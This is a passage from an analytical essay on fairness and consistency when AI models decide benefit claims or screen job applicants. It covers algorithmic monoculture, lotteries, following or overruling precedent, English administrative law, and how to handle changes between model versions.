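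Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score CVs for various jobs, and supposed that each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so this figure doesn't measure unfair exclusion. In a simulated market with a fixed number of jobs, hired applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

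Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separate agreement about merit from shared prejudice. They had ten models choose between pairs of invented job applicants, and varied the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, sex or age. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Exclusion rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it, mainly because the post-trained models agreed more about skills and experience.

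That rise isn't necessarily bad. One applicant in each pair has to lose, so ten models that judged merit perfectly would exclude about half of all applicants. The age gap is more worrying, because after post-training the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of equally qualified younger ones. An older applicant whom one model treats unfairly is likely to face the same bias even at a firm that uses a different model.

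### A better ranking that makes hiring worse

Sharing an algorithm can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than anything it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or buy a better one that its rival can also buy. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

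A small example in one of their models shows how this works. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In a private ranking, the correct order is the most likely, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. The shared ranking is slightly more accurate, because each wrong pair multiplies the probability by 0.46 instead of 0.5. It puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a private ranking.

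| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gets a better result from the shared ranking, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They then get 6.18 each, less than the 6.21 they would have got with private rankings. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second firm making its own assessment might notice her. Both firms miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time with the shared ranking and 11.6% with private ones.

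The loss here is only about half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in another case, and in some models of ranking errors there is no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture, where a whole field relies on one algorithm, doesn't seem to seriously threaten overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies.

Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm can combine many independent assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates hired better people than firms that each used their own estimate, and firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worst. This suggests that the harm comes from relying on too little information, and an office can avoid that while still giving everyone the same answer. But averaging several language models will help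 less than averaging did in these simulations, because the models' errors are not independent, as the simulated errors were.

Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture is that it may stop people from learning. They simulate people choosing in turn between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option is unlucky at first, everyone may abandon it and never discover the mistake. This happens less often when people belong to separate groups that can't see each other's records. A benefit office that refuses every claim like Claim 2 has a similar problem, since it never learns how those claimants would have fared. It could find out through a planned trial of the kind Marmor's argument supports, without varying its everyday decisions.

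### Drawing lots

Creel and Hellman's remedy is to add chance deliberately. For many tasks, developers can build several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes. An employer could pick one of these models at random for each decision. Suppose one model in three misjudges a certain applicant. Three firms that all use that model will all reject her, but if each firm picks at random, the chance that all three use it is 1 in 27. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't. Asking models to diverge doesn't seem to be enough either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices in a game that rewarded them for differing, while people learned to differ.

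The philosopher John Broome also offers an older argument for lotteries. He thinks that if two people have equally strong claims to something they can't share, such as a single donated kidney, fairness requires giving them equal chances. If their claims are unequal, he thinks the person with the stronger claim should get the better chance.

A lottery is a fair way to allocate a single kidney between two patients with the same need, because no reason favours either of them. One objection is that chance is not a reason, and nothing about either patient explains why one gets the kidney and the other does not. That is true, but choosing by lot at least avoids pretending that such a reason exists.

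Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when claims are unequal. They suggest it may require giving the kidney to the person with the stronger claim. They point out that even if that person should ideally have a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance, giving the kidney to the first person for certain would be closer to the ideal than tossing a fair coin.

Broome's argument doesn't support a lottery for late claims, because the office can accept both of two claims with equally good excuses, whereas a kidney can go to only one patient. A lottery would make sense only if the office had a fixed budget that couldn't cover everyone. Even then, the office should hold the draw openly and give equal claims equal chances. A language model's sampling doesn't meet these conditions, because claimants can't see it and it may give the teacher a better chance than the driver.

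### A test for legitimate variation

Taken together, these arguments suggest a test for when an office may decide two similar cases differently, though none of these writers proposes it in this form. The office should be able to name, without mentioning the outcome, a fact that differs between the two cases. That fact should matter to the purpose of the standard, and the office should be willing to give it the same weight in the next case that has it.

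| Reason for deciding differently | Names a fact about the case | Serves the purpose | Would apply next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| This claimant was seriously ill, but at home | yes | yes | yes |
| This claimant wrote a more moving letter about the same facts | yes | no | perhaps |
| This claimant is dying, but the office wouldn't excuse the next dying claimant | yes | perhaps | no |
| The model happened to draw a different word | no | no | no |

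Claim 2 (H, D, W) involves a hospital stay and a long delay, as did the precedent that the office accepted. To refuse Claim 2, the office has to point to a difference, and the obvious one is the warning. An official can state this difference without mentioning the refusal: "We had told this claimant about the deadline, and we hadn't told the earlier claimant."

Whether the warning should count against the claimant depends on when it arrived. Suppose "good cause" is meant to excuse people who couldn't reasonably have filed on time. If the claimant got the warning two months before going into hospital, she had a chance to file while she was well, so it counts against her. If it arrived at her empty flat the day after an ambulance took her to hospital, she had no such chance, and the office can't use it to refuse her claim. The factor "earlier warning" is therefore too broad, and the office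 should record whether the claimant could have acted on the warning.

If the claimant in Claim 2 ignored a usable warning, the office may refuse her claim and record the warning and the long delay as the reason, but only if it would also refuse the next claimant who ignored a usable warning, went into hospital and filed just as late. It must be willing to do so even if that claimant is more likeable or writes a better letter. If it wouldn't, the warning isn't its real reason for refusing Claim 2.

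They may also accept it. The test determines whether a difference can justify a different outcome, but not how much weight the difference should get. An official who cares most about prompt filing may think a usable warning outweighs a hospital stay, while a colleague who cares most about protecting sick people may disagree. The office has to choose one view and keep to it. If it lets the model accept about 500 of the year's 1,000 claims like this one and refuse the rest, it fails the test at the first step, because no official could name a fact that separates the two groups.

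## When to follow an earlier decision that looks wrong

Suppose the office decides to refuse claims like Claim 2 when the claimant ignored a usable warning. A year later a new official, or a new version of the model, concludes that the office should have accepted them, and another such claim arrives. If the office follows its precedent, it refuses a claim that now seems to deserve acceptance. If it doesn't, two people with the same case get different outcomes.

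### Perry's argument

The legal philosopher Adam Perry argues in *Precedent and Fairness* that a court should usually follow its own precedent even when that precedent looks wrong. A lower court has reason to follow a higher one because the higher court probably knows more law. But a court was no more expert a few years ago than it is now, so it needs some other reason to follow its own past decisions.

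Perry first considers a strong fairness principle: however you treated the first case, fairness requires you to treat a like case the same way. He rejects it because executing one innocent person is no reason to execute another. It isn't even a weak reason, since a weak reason could still tip a closely balanced case towards repeating a mistake. He also tries limiting the principle to mistakes in someone's favour. That doesn't help in most civil cases, where a mistake in one side's favour harms the other. (This objection has less force for benefits, where no opposing party loses when a claimant wins.)

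He then defends the weak principle that if you treated the first case correctly, fairness favours treating a like case the same way. Suppose two people commit the same offence, for which the only correct sentence is four months, but one gets four months and the other gets three. The one who got four months can complain that someone no different got less, even though four months wasn't too long.

This seems useless to a court that thinks its precedent was wrong. Perry replies that the court could be mistaken about that. If it departs from the precedent and its new view is right, it decides correctly. If it follows the precedent and the old view was right, it decides correctly and also fairly. Let C be the value of a correct decision and F the extra value of a fair one. The court should follow the precedent if

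P(new view is right) × C < P(old view is right) × (C + F)

Perry thinks the two probabilities are usually equal over short periods, because the court has the same ability and the same relevant evidence. One of his examples is a pair of US Supreme Court cases, four years apart, on nearly identical abortion laws. Seven of the eight judges in the first case also heard the second, and the court deliberated for seventeen weeks each time. If the probabilities are equal, any positive value for F settles the matter. He compares this to choosing between two closed boxes, one of which contains $100. If you get an extra $50 for finding the money in the right-hand box, you should choose that box.

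### Objections to the argument

Westen would object that the weak principle only tells courts to do what is correct anyway. Perry agrees that it is redundant when exactly one decision is correct and the court knows which. But when the court is uncertain, fairness can change which choice has the higher expected value. Fairness also matters when several decisions are correct. If 10 and 12 years are both proportionate for Marmor's robbers, the second court should give 10, as the first did, because this is just as correct and also fair.

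Perry also considers the opposite principle, that repeating a mistake is unfair as well as incorrect, which would cancel the advantage of following precedent. He finds this principle counterintuitive, because someone who gets the same undeserved leniency as an earlier person has nothing to complain about.

He adds that even a sceptic who gives the weak principle a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true should accept his conclusion, because following precedent when the old and new views are equally likely to be right loses nothing and might gain some fairness. That is right for an exact tie, but this sceptic should abandon precedent on very slight evidence. If the new view is 50.1% likely to be right and the old one 49.9%, the sceptic should follow precedent only if fairness is worth about four times as much as correctness.

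Other scholars deny that disagreeing judges are equally reliable. *Resolving peer disagreement about the law* describes the view of William Baude and Ryan Doerfler that judges with different methods of interpretation aren't peers, so neither needs to give weight to the other's opinion. The same could be true of two model versions that interpret "good cause" differently. But a difference in method doesn't show which method is better, so the office would still need evidence that the new version decides more claims correctly.

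### How much better the new decision-maker must be

Perry doesn't work out how accuracy affects his argument, but we can do so for a simple case. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, only one of them is right, and the old and new decision-makers make independent errors. If each is right 80% of the time, only the new one is right in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, and only the old one is right in another 16%. So when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

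Suppose the old decision has a 70% chance of being right and the new one has a 90% chance. The new one alone is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and the old one alone in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. So the new one is right in 27/34 = 79% of disagreements. Putting these figures into Perry's formula shows how valuable fairness must be to justify following the old decision.

| Old one right | New one right | New one right when they disagree | Follow the old decision if fairness is worth more than |
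|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | nothing |
| 80% | 85% | 59% | 0.4 times a correct decision |
| 80% | 90% | 69% | 1.3 times a correct decision |
| 70% | 90% | 79% | 2.9 times a correct decision |

Perry's argument therefore works well for a court whose membership has barely changed, but poorly when a much better model replaces an old one. It also gives little support to precedents that a model produced almost at random. If the model decided only half of a certain kind of claim correctly, an official who decides 80% of them correctly will be right in 80% of their disagreements with the model.

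The errors of two models are unlikely to be independent. If the models are equally accurate, shared errors reduce the number of disagreements without favouring either side. If one is more accurate, shared errors make it more likely to be right when the two disagree. Suppose the old model, with 70% accuracy, and the new one, with 90%, are both wrong on 8% of claims, instead of the 3% we would expect if their errors were independent. The new one alone is then right on 22% of claims and the old one alone on 2%, so the new one is right in 92% of disagreements.

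These figures are all averages, so a model that is better overall can still be worse on a particular kind of claim. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an old model got right and its replacement got wrong. They analysed five updates on one set of programming problems. The old models had solved between 121 and 296 of the analysed problems, and each new model failed on 17 to 40 of the ones its predecessor had solved. Sheng and Lu also tried to predict these failures so that a system could send risky questions back to the old model, but no single warning sign worked best for every task and update.

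### When to overrule

Perry's argument also suggests that a court should overrule a precedent only when it has a reason, beyond its own disagreement, to think it is now more likely to be right. For example, it may have new evidence or be better able to assess the evidence it had before.

He finds support for this in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (itself overruled in 2022), where the US Supreme Court listed questions to ask before overruling a precedent, including whether the rule has proved unworkable and whether the facts behind it have changed. The court that set the precedent couldn't have known the answers. A later court may also have more time or more judges. The UK Supreme Court regularly sits in panels of five, but a request to depart from one of its own decisions is a reason to use a larger panel.

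Clinical guidelines also change mainly because of new evidence. A panel reviews the studies published since the last version and issues a dated replacement. In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues reviewed 17 guidelines from a US government agency and judged that seven needed a major update and six a minor one. They recommended checking guidelines every three years.

In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended low-dose aspirin to many people in their fifties with a raised risk of heart disease. In 2022, after large new trials, it made this an individual choice for people aged 40 to 59 at raised risk and advised people aged 60 or over not to start. Two similar patients could therefore get different advice six years apart without either doctor being inconsistent. A benefit office could likewise set a date for reviewing each precedent, so that a bad one doesn't stay in force just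 because nobody challenges it.

### What changes with a new model version

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) measured how much decisions change between model versions by having twenty models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. On one sample of about two dozen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated only 12% worth accepting. Re-running either version changed its verdict on only one paper. Stating in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't close the gap.

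The newer version seems to have found more faults. When Guo put both versions' critiques into the same neutral format, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model judged that the papers' text supported more than 80% of each version's points. But finding more faults, even real ones, doesn't show where the threshold for acceptance should be. Human reviewers favoured accepting these papers in 31% of their reviews, so by that standard the old version was too lenient and the new one too strict.

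A new version of a model can be more lenient or stricter than the one before. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared models' scores for 977 Brazilian student essays, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Average scores rose by 45 points between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by 133 between 4.5 and 4.6. Judgments can also stay mostly the same when the model changes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that moderation labels were highly consistent between models from different companies, although one model labelled some posts "safe" that another had labelled as threats or intolerance.

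Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways scores can change when the judging model is updated. If all the scores move up or down together, the office can adjust its threshold. If cases change places in the ranking, adjusting the old scores can't restore the order, so the office has to score the cases again. If the new version gives nearly everything the same score, the office shouldn't use it. This happened with an update to Mistral Small, which gave 93% of research proposals a single score while still writing a specific justification for each. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version with about 200 calls on fixed cases to identify the kind of change.

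*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that returning to the older model after a successful upgrade can lose a larger number of correct judgments than the upgrade did.

Showing the new version the office's precedents won't necessarily preserve the old standard. In the refund study, Yao and colleagues changed the recorded outcomes of the past cases they showed to models. Four of the seven models moved towards those outcomes, DeepSeek by 39 percentage points, but the researchers detected no such effect in the largest Claude and GPT models. If an office switched from DeepSeek to one of these, its precedents might have much less influence.

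### What English law asks of officials

English courts have considered how far officials must follow earlier decisions. *Consistency in Administrative Law* (Perry, 2023) discusses Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey, who were still in prison eighteen years after a murder when it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence against them. One assessor reduced Robinson's compensation by 10% because of his criminal record, and another reduced Hickey's by 25%, though Hickey's record was no worse. Hickey lost his legal challenge because the courts held that the second assessor was entitled to use his own judgment.

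Perry thinks the courts were probably wrong. He argues that the second assessor should have followed the first, because both were distinguished barristers with similar evidence. He proposes that once a claimant shows that an official decided a like case more favourably, the official should have to prove that the new decision is more likely to be correct. An office using a new model could try to meet this burden with test results, provided they covered the kind of claim in dispute.

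The law doesn't go this far. In a 2018 case about fines for tobacco companies, the UK Supreme Court called consistency "a generally desirable objective, but not an absolute rule". An authority that makes a mistake in one party's favour needn't repeat it for others (Monckton Chambers, *Two wrongs don't make a right*, 2018). Foran argues in *The Cornerstone of Our Law* (2022) that officials should still have to justify treating people inconsistently, and that courts can enforce this by asking whether the inconsistency was reasonable.

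Planning law has a more specific requirement, and the leading case is the Court of Appeal's *North Wiltshire DC v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1992). In 1982, an inspector had refused permission for a house in a walled garden because the site was outside the village. Another inspector later treated the garden as part of the village and allowed a house there without mentioning the earlier decision. The court held that an inspector may depart from an earlier decision like this one, but must first consider the importance of consistency and then give reasons.

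Estates Gazette describes the court's practical test as whether the new decision would necessarily disagree with a critical aspect of the old one. In the Queen's Bench Division's *Gladman Developments Ltd v SSHCLG* (2019), the inspector had to explain departing from earlier decisions that addressed the same issue, even though there were many earlier decisions on both sides.

This duty suits an AI system because it lets the system correct mistakes but rules out accidental changes. The reason should also pass the test for legitimate variation, whether an official or a model wrote it.

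### Changing the office's model

To meet such a duty, the office needs to record each claim's facts, outcome and reason, along with the model version, the prompt and the rule then in force. It can't rely on re-running the old model later, because the provider may withdraw access, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study.

Before switching versions, the office should run the new one on old claims. Suppose it replays 1,000 claims, and the old version was right on 70% of them while the new one is right on 90%. If their errors are independent, 340 outcomes will change, of which 270 are corrections and 70 are new mistakes. Both versions will get another 30 claims wrong, and the comparison won't reveal those errors because the outcomes don't change. The office should therefore also check a sample of the claims on which the versions agree.

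Officials should read the changed claims without knowing which version gave which answer. What they find determines what to do next.

| Finding | New claims | Past claims |
|---|---|---|
| The new version is wrong | keep the old outcome and fix the system | leave as they are |
| The old version was wrong | overrule the precedent and record why | reopen the refusals |
| Both outcomes are defensible | keep the old outcome | leave as they are |
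| The rule has changed since | apply the new rule from its start date | judge by the rule in force then |

The third row follows from Perry's argument, unless the office has a good reason to change its policy. For the fourth, the office should give the model the text of the old rule during the replay and check that the model used it. Otherwise, the replay could make correct old decisions look like errors. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on cases governed by old and new versions of the law. All of them scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law ones.

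If the office does change its standard, it should publish the change, the reason and the date it takes effect. It should also write to people it refused under the old standard, who otherwise have no way of knowing that their claims might now succeed. Existing practice is less generous. US Social Security rules let officials reopen a decision within a year for any reason, and later for reasons such as new evidence, but a changed legal interpretation alone isn't good cause for reopening a decision after the first year.

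Such limits make old decisions final and save officials from searching through old files. The second reason is weaker for an office whose records let it find every refusal that relied on the overruled precedent. But the office can let wrongly accepted claims stand, because the claimants may already have spent the money in good faith. It can still stop using the decisions to accept those claims as precedents.
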